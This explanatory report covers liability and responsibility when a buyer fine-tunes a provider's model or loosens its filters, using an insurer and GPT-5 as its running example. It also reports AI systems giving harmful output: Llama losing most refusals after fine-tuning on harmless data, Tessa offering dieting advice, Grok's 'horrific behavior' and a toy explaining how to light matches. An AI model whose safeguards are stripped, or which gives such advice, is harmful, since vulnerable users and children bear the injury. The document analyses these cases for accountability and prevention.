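The insurer will have less influence over these terms than a large bank. It can still reject a model whose terms don't suit it, or use that model only for work that doesn't involve patient data. If it buys through a reseller, it needs answers from both the reseller and the model's developer, because one may run the monitoring while the other decides which models require it.

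The insurer can check some of the answers itself by sending a transcript about an invented patient through the finished system. It can then see whether a record appears in its own storage, which employees can open it, and whether it is deleted on time. It can't check this way whether the provider has kept a copy, so it has to rely on the contract and on whatever an outside auditor has been allowed to inspect.

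## Assigning legal duties and costs before deployment

The contract covers more than retention, but it can divide only the duties that the law lets the two companies allocate. Before negotiating the other terms, the insurer's lawyer needs to know which duties statutes and courts will impose regardless of the contract. Suppose the insurer sells policies in the European Union, the United States and Canada, and fine-tunes GPT-5 through Microsoft.

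### Whether the system is high-risk

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include those used to assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Summarising claims calls and answering policyholders' questions are not on the list of high-risk uses. But if an underwriter began using the summaries to set renewal premiums, the system would be serving a listed purpose. The Act exempts some systems that only prepare material for a human decision, but never one that profiles people. A running summary of someone's health claims comes close to a profile.

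The European Commission published draft guidelines on this classification on 19 May 2026. They are not strictly binding, but Simon, Ridgway and colleagues expect them to influence regulators (*AI Act Update*, 2026).

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, they begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as insurance pricing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. A customised deployment may not stay exempt for long, because the buyer has to move to a successor when the provider retires the base model, and that could well count as a significant change.

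Since 2 August 2026, anyone who supplies a chatbot under their own name has been legally required to make sure people know they are talking to an AI system. For the policyholder assistant, this duty probably falls on the insurer.

### How a buyer becomes a provider under the AI Act

The AI Act distinguishes the provider, the company that develops a system or puts its name on it, from the deployer, the company that uses it. The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks, document and test the system, and assess its conformity with the Act before release. The deployer of such a system must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep its logs.

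A buyer can move from the second group to the first. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page gives three ways in which this happens:

- The buyer puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A contract can allocate the duties differently in this case.
- The buyer substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
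- The buyer changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

A modification is substantial if the original conformity assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the purpose that the assessment covered. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper that received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, describes a retailer with a system for ranking job applicants. The retailer starts using it to choose staff for promotion, feeds it attendance and performance records, and adds video analysis. Together, these changes are probably substantial.

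Smaller changes are harder to classify. For example, the retailer might retrain the system on the past year's applications or lower the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings. Lowering the cut-off resembles adjusting a content filter, because it can alter the risk without changing any code or training data. The classification depends largely on how many future changes the vendor described in its first assessment. If the vendor describes them broadly, its customers don't have to repeat the assessment.

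A company can change an AI system's purpose, and with it the company's own legal status, without modifying the model. In another of CERRE's cases, a company sends CVs and a prompt template to a general-purpose AI system and gets back a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system under the AI Act, although it has changed no weights. The insurer could take on the same status by adding one line to a prompt to ask for a health-risk score. Fine-tuning the model to write better claim codes is a larger technical change, but it might leave the insurer's status unchanged.

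It is unclear whether a company becomes a provider under the AI Act when it gives all its staff a general assistant and some use it to compare job candidates. CERRE warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers. An insurer can reduce the uncertainty by writing down the assistant's permitted purposes and keeping its summaries out of the underwriting software.

### What the first supplier must hand over

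When a buyer takes over as provider of a system under the AI Act, the original provider loses that status for that system but must help the new one. Since July 2026, Article 25 has specified that this help includes adequate technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. This would help a buyer whose supplier does not publish its pass marks or let customers inspect the weights.

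The original supplier can avoid these obligations by clearly stating that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. Read literally, that exception makes the whole paragraph inapplicable, including the sentence that releases the original supplier from its status. A court would more likely read it as removing only the duty to help. Either way, the insurer should look for such a statement before planning a pricing tool.

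A separate rule in the AI Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a model or other component for it. The rule exempts free and open-source tools other than general-purpose models. Read literally, it would require an insurer that downloads an open-weight model for a high-risk use to have an agreement with the developer, which may not know the insurer exists. Companies that break either rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies.

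Companies that deploy a high-risk system must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, so the insurer would still have to keep its own records despite choosing zero data retention at Microsoft. The Digital Omnibus lets companies use health data to find and correct bias where this is strictly necessary, but only if no other party can access the data. An insurer relying on that permission should be wary of uploading the data to a provider's hosted testing tool.

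### A ban that depends on safeguards

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned certain systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent. A company may not market a system to produce such material. It also may not market one that can foreseeably and repeatedly do so without significant technical modification, unless the system has reasonable and adequate safeguards.

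The possible safeguards listed in the regulation include refusal training, content filters and abuse detection, which the three kinds of customisation can weaken. The ban has little bearing on an insurer's text assistant. But a provider that switched off an image model's filters for one buyer, and stopped monitoring that buyer's traffic, would have a harder time defending its remaining safeguards. The buyer breaks the ban on use only if it uses the system to make the prohibited material.

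### The one-third rule for modified models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which already apply. Providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate and reduce serious risks and report incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The insurer needs to know whether it would take on these duties by fine-tuning GPT-5.

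The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) answer that it would only if the training significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computing operations that went into the original model. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the line is

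(3 × 10²⁵) / 3 = 10²⁵

The guidelines estimate training compute as 6 × *P* × *D*, where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. Suppose the insurer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 50 million tokens, or about 8,300 transcripts. The job takes

6 × 10¹¹ × (5 × 10⁷) = 3 × 10¹⁹ operations

which is about 330,000 times below the line. To reach it, the insurer would need 17 trillion tokens, or nearly three billion transcripts. Even a job with 10 billion tokens, the amount that Harvey and OpenAI added for their case-law model, would fall short by a factor of about 1,700.

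The insurer does not know how much computing OpenAI used to train GPT-5. If a buyer cannot find out or estimate that figure, the European Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. The insurer doesn't know GPT-5's size either, but even if the model had 10 trillion parameters, the fine-tuning job would reach only about 1/1,100 of the threshold for a model with systemic risk.

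A model can lose most of its refusals after training that uses far less than the threshold of one third of the original training compute. Llama 3.1 8B did so when Guo and colleagues trained it on 100 harmless examples. If the examples averaged 100 tokens, each pass through them took about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations. Meta trained the original model on about 15 trillion tokens, so the threshold is about 2.4 × 10²³ operations, some 500 million times the compute of one pass.

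### What the threshold misses

The Commission measures compute because companies can usually calculate it in advance and because a relative threshold treats small and large models alike. A very large training job is also likely to change a model in ways that its original developer could not foresee. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach the threshold and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

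Compute thresholds measure how much someone trained a model, not how the training changed it. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) lists this as a drawback because the thresholds miss small training jobs that remove safeguards. A developer can also stop just short of the limit. The law firm DLA Piper reports on its blog, Technology's Legal Edge, that it has seen institutions quickly change an open-weight model's capabilities without a particularly large dataset.

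Because the text makes the one-third threshold only indicative, a regulator could argue that a small fine-tuning job that removed the refusals from a very capable model had significantly changed its systemic risk. The buyer's lawyer would cite the European Commission's *General FAQ*, which presents the threshold as the rule and says that most fine-tuning falls below it. Neither document is binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question.

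It may also be unclear who modified the model. When a buyer fine-tunes through an API, the Commission decides case by case and treats control of the weights as potentially important. Microsoft holds the weights of the insurer's tuned GPT-5, which suggests that the insurer may not be the modifier. A company that downloads an open-weight model and trains it on its own machines can't make this argument, because it controls the weights itself.

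A buyer that crossed the threshold would have to document only its own changes and data. If the model posed systemic risk, the buyer would also take on the safety duties and have to notify the Commission. These duties would apply even to a model kept in-house if its use were essential to a service for others, because the Commission counts such use as placing the model on the market.

### Compensation under EU product liability law

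The AI Act mainly provides for regulators and fines. A policyholder who is hurt will seek compensation under the European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), which covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including AI accessed through the cloud. The injured person must prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them, but not negligence. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses, so the insurer's test records may matter long after launch.

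The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, but not purely financial losses. A company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people even if it was not at fault. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive with JPMorgan's terms, which leave customers to bear the losses caused by its AI agent. If the insurer's assistant gave the father a wrong figure for a safe dose and his son was poisoned, the family could claim under the directive, but the father would need another legal basis if the assistant wrongly told him that the policy did not cover the hospital bill.

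Even the poisoning case is uncertain. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* defines a product as defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect. But in 2021 the Court of Justice held that the Austrian newspaper *Krone* was not a defective product for printing bad health advice, which told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The new directive also distinguishes software from information. A claimant would argue that an assistant's answers are the way the software works, and the defence would argue that they are information. No EU court has yet settled the question for chatbots.

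### Who counts as the manufacturer

The definition of "manufacturer" quoted by DataGuidance, a legal-information service, includes anyone who develops a product for their own use or puts their name on one that someone else made. An insurer that offers an assistant under its own brand is therefore likely to be the manufacturer of the finished product. The model's developer is likely to be the manufacturer of a component, which would make it liable if a defect in that component caused the harm.

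A company also becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. Where product-safety law sets no test of its own, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes an existing one or increases the risk. Fine-tuning that raised the harmful-response rate from 2% to 20% would clearly increase the risk. It is harder to say whether the change was unforeseen, because a company that sells fine-tuning expects customers to use it but may not anticipate a particular dataset.

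Nobody has settled whether fine-tuning through a provider's own service is outside the provider's control. The directive defines control to include modifications by others that the manufacturer "authorises or consents to". The injured person would argue that Microsoft sold the service, screened the data, ran the training on its own machines, tested the result and could have blocked it. Microsoft could reply that the insurer chose the examples and that it never agreed to training that weakened the refusals. It might also cite the directive's preamble, under which making it technically possible to connect other components is not by itself consent. But running the whole training job goes well beyond making a connection possible, so the injured person seems to have the better argument.

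If the provider controlled the training, it cannot escape liability just because the defect appeared after the original model went on sale. Otherwise, it can try to show that the model was probably not defective when supplied. That defence is easier when a buyer has downloaded the weights, although a licence that expressly permits changes might count as authorisation. The insurer can be held liable in either case because its name is on the assistant. The dispute is over whether the family can also sue the provider, and how much the provider contributes.

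The date of a modification can also matter, because the directive treats a substantially modified product as newly supplied. An insurer's assistant launched in November 2026 may start under the old law, under which the status of software was disputed, and come under the new law when the insurer retrains it.

### Gaps between countries

A directive depends on national legislation, and EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for it. Not every country will meet that deadline. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that Austria's consultation on a draft law had ended on 12 November, but that there was still no government bill before parliament.

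An injured person generally cannot enforce an EU directive directly against a private company. National courts must interpret their existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. Even so, an Austrian family injured in January could have a weaker claim than a family in a country that met the deadline. The insurer should check the law wherever its policyholders live.

National law also still largely governs claims that require proof of fault. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove, then withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discusses the resulting gaps and argues for a new European approach. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that lawmakers were split over reviving such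 rules. A contract that will last several years should specify who pays for compliance if they are revived.

### American law on altered products

In the United States, state law governs most injury claims, and courts have not agreed on when software is a product. Where product liability law applies, a manufacturer can often defend itself by showing that someone substantially altered the product after the sale. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker injured his hand. New York's highest court ruled for the manufacturer because the employer's change defeated a safety feature.

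A provider could compare that hole to the damage a buyer's training data does to a model's refusals. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), however, the same court let a claim proceed over a forklift with a removable overhead guard, because a jury could find that the manufacturer had deliberately designed it for use without the guard. An adjustable content filter looks more like the removable guard than the solid gate. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), the court added that a manufacturer may have to warn about the danger of removing a guard, even if the alteration defeats a design claim. A provider that offers fine-tuning and knows it can weaken refusals would be wise to warn its buyers.

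Under the component-supplier doctrine, a company that supplies a sound component is generally not liable for a dangerous finished product unless it substantially participated in integrating the component into the design. Selling ordinary API access probably doesn't count as substantial participation. Microsoft's engineers come much closer to it when they help Frontier Tuning customers define their tasks and scoring.

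A federal court in Florida considered a similar argument in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. In 2025 the court allowed product claims against the chatbot's maker to proceed. It also allowed a claim that Google was liable as a component manufacturer, because the complaint alleged that Google had helped integrate its models into the product. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so there was no verdict on how to divide responsibility.

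### The "autonomous AI" defence and two other rulings

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The word "modified" covers a buyer that fine-tunes a model. That buyer can still argue that its system did not cause the injury, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. The statute leaves courts to divide responsibility between the developer, the modifier and the user.

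*Mobley v. Workday* shows how a software supplier can become liable for its customers' decisions. Derek Mobley says he was rejected for more than 100 jobs by employers that used Workday's screening software, and alleges discrimination by race, age and disability. In 2024 a federal court in California let him sue Workday as the employers' agent, on the theory that they had delegated part of the work of rejecting candidates to it. In 2025 the court let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated, or how liability would change if an employer's own settings or training data had caused the bias. Both rulings rest on employment law, but a supplier whose system decides insurance claims could face a similar argument.

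In the Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, and the airline then refused to pay it. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It found that Air Canada had negligently misrepresented its policy and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. Decisions of this small-claims tribunal do not bind other courts. No technology supplier took part in the case, so the decision does not address whether an airline could recover the money from a company that had supplied or tuned the model. It does show how a policyholder might recover the kind of financial loss that the EU directive excludes.

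### What providers promise in their contracts

The standard terms that the three companies published in 2025 are broadly similar, though large buyers can negotiate their own.

| Term | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of the use policy | Buyer covers resulting claims by outsiders | Buyer covers resulting claims by outsiders | Buyer must follow the code of conduct or risk suspension |
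| Copyright claims over outputs | Covers API customers | Covers paying commercial customers | Covers customers who meet its conditions |
| Customisation that can end this cover | Disabling or ignoring filters; training on files without the necessary rights | Changing the service or outputs; claims arising from the buyer's data | Turning off required filters; training on data without the necessary rights |
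| General limit on liability | About a year's fees | About a year's fees | Usually a year's fees |

An indemnity is a promise to defend someone against a claim and pay whatever is owed as a result. The providers' main indemnities cover intellectual property claims. Under their standard terms, none of the providers promises to pay if an answer from a tuned model injures a policyholder, and a buyer may have to indemnify the provider if the buyer's own application causes a claim.

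Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment makes its indemnity conditional on safeguards. For text, the customer must keep the protected-material filter and the jailbreak filter switched on in blocking mode. For code, the protected-material filter may label matches instead of blocking them, as long as the customer complies with any licence cited. The customer also needs a system prompt that tells the model to avoid infringement, and a test report to show Microsoft if someone sues. If the customer trained the model, it must have had the right to use the training data.

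If the insurer turns off the protected-material filter because it sometimes blocks quotations from medical guidelines, and a publisher then sues over copied text, the insurer may have to pay for its own defence. Delayed filtering carries a similar risk, because Microsoft warns that its copyright commitment may not cover material flagged after the user has seen it. The commitment does not specifically require the self-harm filter, so loosening that filter through Microsoft's ordinary settings should not affect the cover. The insurer should still get written confirmation, because the commitment also has a general condition against disabling or interfering with filters.

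Making indemnity depend on filters gives buyers a financial reason to keep them on, but only for risks the provider shares. Providers offer no comparable indemnity for injuries, so a buyer has none to lose by loosening a self-harm filter. A provider could create the same incentive by offering limited cover for injury claims if the buyer keeps agreed filters on and retests the model after every training job.

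### Why a contract cannot bind an injured outsider

The poisoned boy never agreed to Microsoft's terms, so their liability cap does not limit what he can claim. The EU directive also prevents companies from using a contract to exclude or limit their liability to an injured person. If two companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can generally claim the whole amount from either. The contract then affects how much of that money the company that paid can recover from the other.

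Suppose a court awards the family €2 million and finds the insurer and the provider equally responsible. The family collects everything from the insurer. Without a contract, the insurer could expect to recover €1 million from the provider. If a contract capped such claims at one year's fees, and the insurer had paid €300,000 in fees over the past year, it would recover €300,000 and bear €1.7 million itself. If the insurer had gone bankrupt, the family could have claimed the full €2 million from the provider, whose right to reimbursement from the insurer would be worth very little.

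A liability cap tied to fees gives especially poor protection for a small deployment with serious risks, because a cheap chatbot can cause injuries as severe as an expensive one can. The insurer can ask for a higher, fixed cap on injury claims, at least for defects in the provider's part of the system. It should also check whether its own liability policy covers claims involving generative AI, since standard forms introduced in the United States in January 2026 let liability insurers exclude them.

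Regulatory duties are just as hard to transfer by contract. If the insurer changes the system's purpose and so becomes the provider of a high-risk pricing system under the AI Act, a regulator can still fine the insurer even if the contract names Microsoft as the responsible party.

### Duties in the insurer's deployment

The following division assumes that the insurer offers the assistant under its own name and does not use it for pricing.

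| Duty or cost | Who should bear it | What to settle in writing |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the system out of high-risk uses | Insurer | Permitted purposes, and a bar on using summaries for pricing |
| Telling policyholders that they are using AI | Insurer | The wording and where it appears |
| Describing the base model and its known failures | OpenAI, with Microsoft passing the information on | Notice of new failures and of the model's retirement |
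| Rights to the training data, and removal of patients' details | Insurer | A record of where each dataset came from |
| Running the training job and screening the result | Microsoft | Which checks it makes, and who counts as the modifier |
| Testing the tuned model with its final filters | Insurer | Technical access, and the result that would stop the release |
| Loosening the self-harm filter | Insurer, within Microsoft's limits | Which users it covers, and confirmation that copyright cover continues |
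| Keeping logs and answering misuse alerts | Insurer, with Microsoft supplying the alerts | Retention periods, named contacts and deadlines |
| Copyright claims over the assistant's answers | Microsoft, while the insurer meets its conditions | The required filters, system prompt and test report |
| Wrong answers that cost a policyholder money | Insurer | A right to recover from Microsoft if its service caused the error |
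| Injury to a policyholder or an outsider | Insurer first, with a contribution from Microsoft or OpenAI if their part was defective | A higher cap for injuries, and a duty to preserve and share evidence |
| New legal duties during the contract | Whichever company controls the part affected | A date for reviewing the terms, and a right to leave |

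## Finding who is responsible after harm

A contract can specify which company must test a model, but after an injury someone has to find out whether that company ran the test and whether the test would have prevented the harm. In the earlier example, the insurer's assistant gives the father the wrong figure for a safe dose of painkillers, and the overdose poisons his son. The insurer had fine-tuned the model and loosened the assistant's self-harm filter, so the cause could be either change, both together, or something else.

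People mean different things when they ask who was responsible. A company is causally responsible if what it did, or failed to do, made a difference to the outcome. It is morally responsible if it also deserves blame, which requires that it could have acted differently and knew, or should have known, what it was doing. Someone has role responsibility when a job, contract or promise gives them a particular duty. An engineer who ran the training job may have helped cause the poisoning without deserving blame, while a manager who skipped a required test has failed in his role even if the test would have found nothing. Legal liability is separate, since product liability law can make a company pay even if it was not at fault.

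### Preserving the evidence

The insurer should take the assistant offline at once, but copy everything before anyone repairs it. Some of the evidence may last only a few weeks:

| Evidence | Who is likely to hold it | How it can disappear |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the account that sent it | Insurer; provider, unless zero data retention applies | Automatic deletion, often after 30 days |
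| System prompt, retrieved documents and filter settings | Insurer | Someone edits them to fix the problem |
| The fine-tuned model and the original | Provider | The provider retires the base model |
| Training data and test reports | Both | Routine deletion, or staff who leave |
| Complaints, alerts and approvals | Both | They sit in the inboxes of people who don't know they matter |

The investigators then reconstruct the settings in use during the conversation, which may differ from those the insurer approved. A coding mistake could have given the father the claims handlers' configuration, or the filter could have been down that evening and let everything through.

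### Finding which change made the difference

Next, the investigators give the father's exact conversation to the original model and the fine-tuned one, each with the default filter and the looser one. Models choose their words partly at random, so each combination needs many runs. Suppose these are the numbers of dangerous answers that get past the filter in 1,000 runs:

| | Default filter | Looser filter |
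|---|---|---|
| **Original model** | 2 | 15 |
| **Fine-tuned model** | 40 | 300 |

The father used the combination in the bottom right corner. If a dangerous answer appears in a share *p* of runs with a change and *q* without it, the chance that his answer depended on the change is at least

(*p* − *q*) / *p*

This is (300 − 15) / 300, or 95%, for the fine-tuning and (300 − 40) / 300, or about 87%, for the filter. The two figures add up to more than 100% because most of the dangerous answers needed both changes. The investigators therefore can't assign one share of the cause to the fine-tuning and the rest to the filter.

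If all four combinations had given similar results, the investigators would have had to look elsewhere, for example at the system prompt or a retrieved document. xAI did this in July 2025, after an update led its chatbot Grok into what its team called "horrific behavior". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update was live for 16 hours. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), xAI says it ran experiments and ablations, which remove one part of a system at a time to see whether the behaviour stops. It traced the problem to particular lines in Grok's instructions, including an instruction to reply "just like a human".

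xAI could do this quickly because it controlled the model, the instructions and the history of changes. The insurer would need Microsoft to run the original model and the filter as it stood that day, and Microsoft might have updated or retired either one. Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues, in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, argue that AI supply chains generally lack the practices that help other industries identify a fault, isolate it and correct it.

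### Who knew, who could have prevented it and who benefited

The reruns establish only causes. To assign blame, the investigators have to read the test reports, complaints and emails from before the release. According to the political theorist Dennis Thompson in *Designing Responsibility* (2017), ignorance excuses people only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive who did not foresee the exact mistake is not excused if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, for instance because her staff had strong reasons to finish quickly.

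The investigators should also find out who had the authority to stop the release. Officials who say they had no choice usually mean that they disliked their options, so Thompson recommends specifying which alternatives they had. For example, a product manager at the insurer may have been unable to cancel the assistant but able to delay its release by a week.

Benefit is weaker evidence of responsibility than knowledge or control, because nearly everyone involved in a commercial product benefits from it. Microsoft earns fees, the insurer saves staff time, and the manager may have earned a bonus for launching on schedule. But benefit can explain why someone ignored a warning. It also helps determine who should pay for repairs, since it is fair to take back what a company saved by skipping a test.

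### When the logs are missing

If the insurer had zero data retention and kept no records of its own, the father's screenshot might be the only evidence of what the assistant told him. It wouldn't show the filter settings, the model version or the documents the assistant used. Investigators could ask the current system the same question and might find that it gives a dangerous answer 30% of the time. That would show that the system could cause such an injury, but if someone had changed the settings since, it would be weak evidence of what happened that evening.

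Companies often keep the wrong records because they can't see enough of the supply chain they belong to. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) study systems in which several companies pass data to one another to produce a single result. They use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit on how much of the chain each company can see, which is usually only the one or two companies nearest to it. A company may therefore not know who will later ask it for an explanation, or which records it would need to give one. Customers may also be unable to tell where in the chain a fault arose.

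For each answer, the insurer could store a small record with no patient data: the time, the model version, the filter configuration, the classifier's ratings, any error codes and the reference numbers of retrieved documents. With that record and the screenshot, the investigators could attempt the reruns. If the insurer chose to keep nothing, it is at least partly at fault for not knowing what its assistant said, and it should not escape blame just because nobody can prove it.

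### Tessa

In 2023, two organisations disputed responsibility for a chatbot called Tessa. Researchers had built it to help prevent eating disorders, with funding from the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA). Tessa could give only a limited number of prewritten answers. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped lead the team, said they chose this design because AI wasn't ready for people with eating disorders. The company Cass ran Tessa as a free service.

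Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Tessa, the chatbot of the National Eating Disorder Association (NEDA), gave dieting advice to Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had herself had an eating disorder. Tessa told her she could lose one to two pounds a week, should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and should aim for a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. Such advice can worsen an eating disorder. NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent it her screenshots. Less than a week earlier, it had announced that Tessa would replace its helpline staff, according to *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023). NEDA later said that it had made the two decisions separately.

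Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, said the company had changed Tessa in 2022 as part of a "systems upgrade". The upgrade included a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI to write new replies. Rauws said NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive said that Cass had never told the charity about it, and that NEDA would not have approved it.

Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating-disorder charity, had already complained in October 2022 that Tessa told her to replace crisps with "healthy" snacks. The wording was quickly removed, but its origin is still disputed. Rauws said it was one of the prewritten answers, while Fitzsimmons-Craft said her team had not written it. Rauws also said that in early 2023 NEDA reported an answer from the generative feature that broke its guidelines. He declined to give details because Cass's privacy policy protected the user's data, and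 NEDA's chief executive said she did not know which incident he meant.

Outsiders can't settle the argument over consent without the contract and the messages between the two organisations. But both had reason to check Tessa before Maxwell did. NEDA had seen Ostroff's complaint seven months earlier, and Cass, by its founder's account, knew the generative feature had already gone wrong. If the contract covered the upgrade, NEDA had agreed to a change it did not understand in a tool for vulnerable people. If it did not, Cass had removed Tessa's main safeguard, its limited set of answers, without permission.

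The Tessa case shows how easily two organisations can lose track of who approved a change. Cass's upgrade was neither fine-tuning nor a filter change requested by a buyer, so the case can't be used to estimate how often those cause harm. The reporting documents harmful advice but no injury traced to it.

### Other incidents

There is no well-documented public case since then of an injury traced to a buyer's fine-tuning of a provider's model, or to a content filter that a buyer had loosened. In the closest fine-tuning case, reported shortly before Tessa's failure, a Belgian man died after talking to a chatbot on an app called Chai. The company behind the app had fine-tuned GPT-J, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI. In an article held by the AI Incident Database, one of Chai's founders said it would be wrong to blame EleutherAI's model, because his own company had made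 the chatbot "more emotional, fun and engaging". Companies rarely accept responsibility for a customisation so openly. But nobody can say whether the fine-tuning made the difference without comparing the original and tuned models on the man's conversations.

In November 2025, researchers at the consumer group PIRG found that Kumma, a talking teddy bear that used GPT-4o by default, would explain how to find and light matches and would discuss sex in detail. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI suspended the bear's maker, FoloToy, for breaking OpenAI's policies. Later that month, Futurism found that customers could choose GPT-5.1 for the bear, so the suspension had apparently ended. PIRG's findings came from test conversations, and the reports mention no fine-tuning or loosened filter.

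More recent lawsuits also concern other kinds of harm. In October 2026, several US states sued OpenAI over the effects of its own products, including those of ChatGPT on children, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

The lack of cases is weak evidence that customised deployments are safe, because an injured person can't see a filter setting and may not know which company supplied the model. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) calls the evidence on who supplies whom in the industry relatively underdeveloped.

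### The case for blaming the buyer

The insurer chose the training data and asked for the looser filter. It also knew that worried parents would use the assistant, and could have tried the father's question before launch. Many engineers would agree that this makes the buyer responsible. *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) draws on interviews with 27 people who build AI systems. The interviewees generally believed that control over a system's effects grows as the system gets closer to a particular use. One, who built demonstrations of machine translation, placed "the final responsibility" with the client who deploys the service.

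But the interviews also give a reason to distrust that view, because people at every point in the chain tended to think responsibility lay with someone else. One researcher compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer's pipe ends up as a gun barrel. A technical lead at a virtual-reality company, which was much closer to its users, was relieved that programme managers kept him away from them. Widder and Nafus attribute this partly to modular programming, which lets engineers work on one component without understanding the rest. This makes software easier to build, but it also lets engineers treat the people their work affects as someone else's responsibility.

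A buyer may also be unable to do what others expect of it. Cobbe and colleagues point out that many customers are small companies that have no access to the model, know little about how the provider made it, and could not negotiate their contract.

### The case for blaming the provider

Providers have known about the risks of fine-tuning for years. In January 2024, Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* warned policymakers about them, including the risk from harmless training data. A provider can use weights the buyer can't see to measure the damage fine-tuning does to each model, and can compare it with thousands of other fine-tuning jobs. Because providers sell a service with a known hazard and have the best tools for detecting it, they should at least use those tools and tell buyers what they find.

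Cobbe and colleagues also argue that if a provider keeps so much control over a service after the sale, it should keep some responsibility for what happens through its use. Providers write contracts that let them change or withdraw a service at will while disclaiming that responsibility.

This argument is strongest for hazards common to many deployments. Microsoft can measure whether training has weakened a model's refusals, but because it is removed from users, it may not know that the insurer's policyholders ask about doses for children. Lack of access also limits what the buyer can test.

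### The case for holding both fully responsible

Both companies may have failed if each had information or control that the other lacked. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a 2026 paper on AI supply chains, proposes judging each company by its contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. It also argues that investigating suppliers as well should not reduce the user's own responsibility.

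In *On complicity and compromise* (2017), the doctor Chiara Lepora and the philosopher Robert Goodin explain how two parties can both be responsible without sharing blame equally. They call people who commit a wrong together co-principals, and hold each of them fully responsible for the outcome. People who contribute to somebody else's wrong are complicit, to a degree that depends on how they contributed.

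Customisation can turn a supplier from a contributor to harm into a co-principal. Reagle, in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives the example of a researcher who improves a face-recognition algorithm. She contributes to any later misuse but does not join in it, and may not deserve blame. Consultants who customise and install a tracking system for an oppressive government are co-principals in the oppression. Selling a general fine-tuning service is more like the researcher's work, while engineers who help a buyer train a model for a plainly harmful purpose are in the same position as the consultants.

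The insurer and Microsoft had no such purpose, so neither is automatically to blame for everything the other did. Each is fully responsible for its own failure. The philosophers Braham and van Hees call responsibility fragmented when different people are responsible for different features of one outcome. The insurer might be responsible for releasing an untested assistant, and Microsoft for failing to disclose what it knew.

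### The case for assigning duties in advance

Sometimes nobody has done anything clearly wrong. Suppose Microsoft approves the fine-tuned model and a separate team at the insurer approves the looser filter, each after a proper test, but no one has the job of testing the two together. Braham and van Hees use the term "responsibility void" for an outcome that several people produce but for which none of them is responsible.

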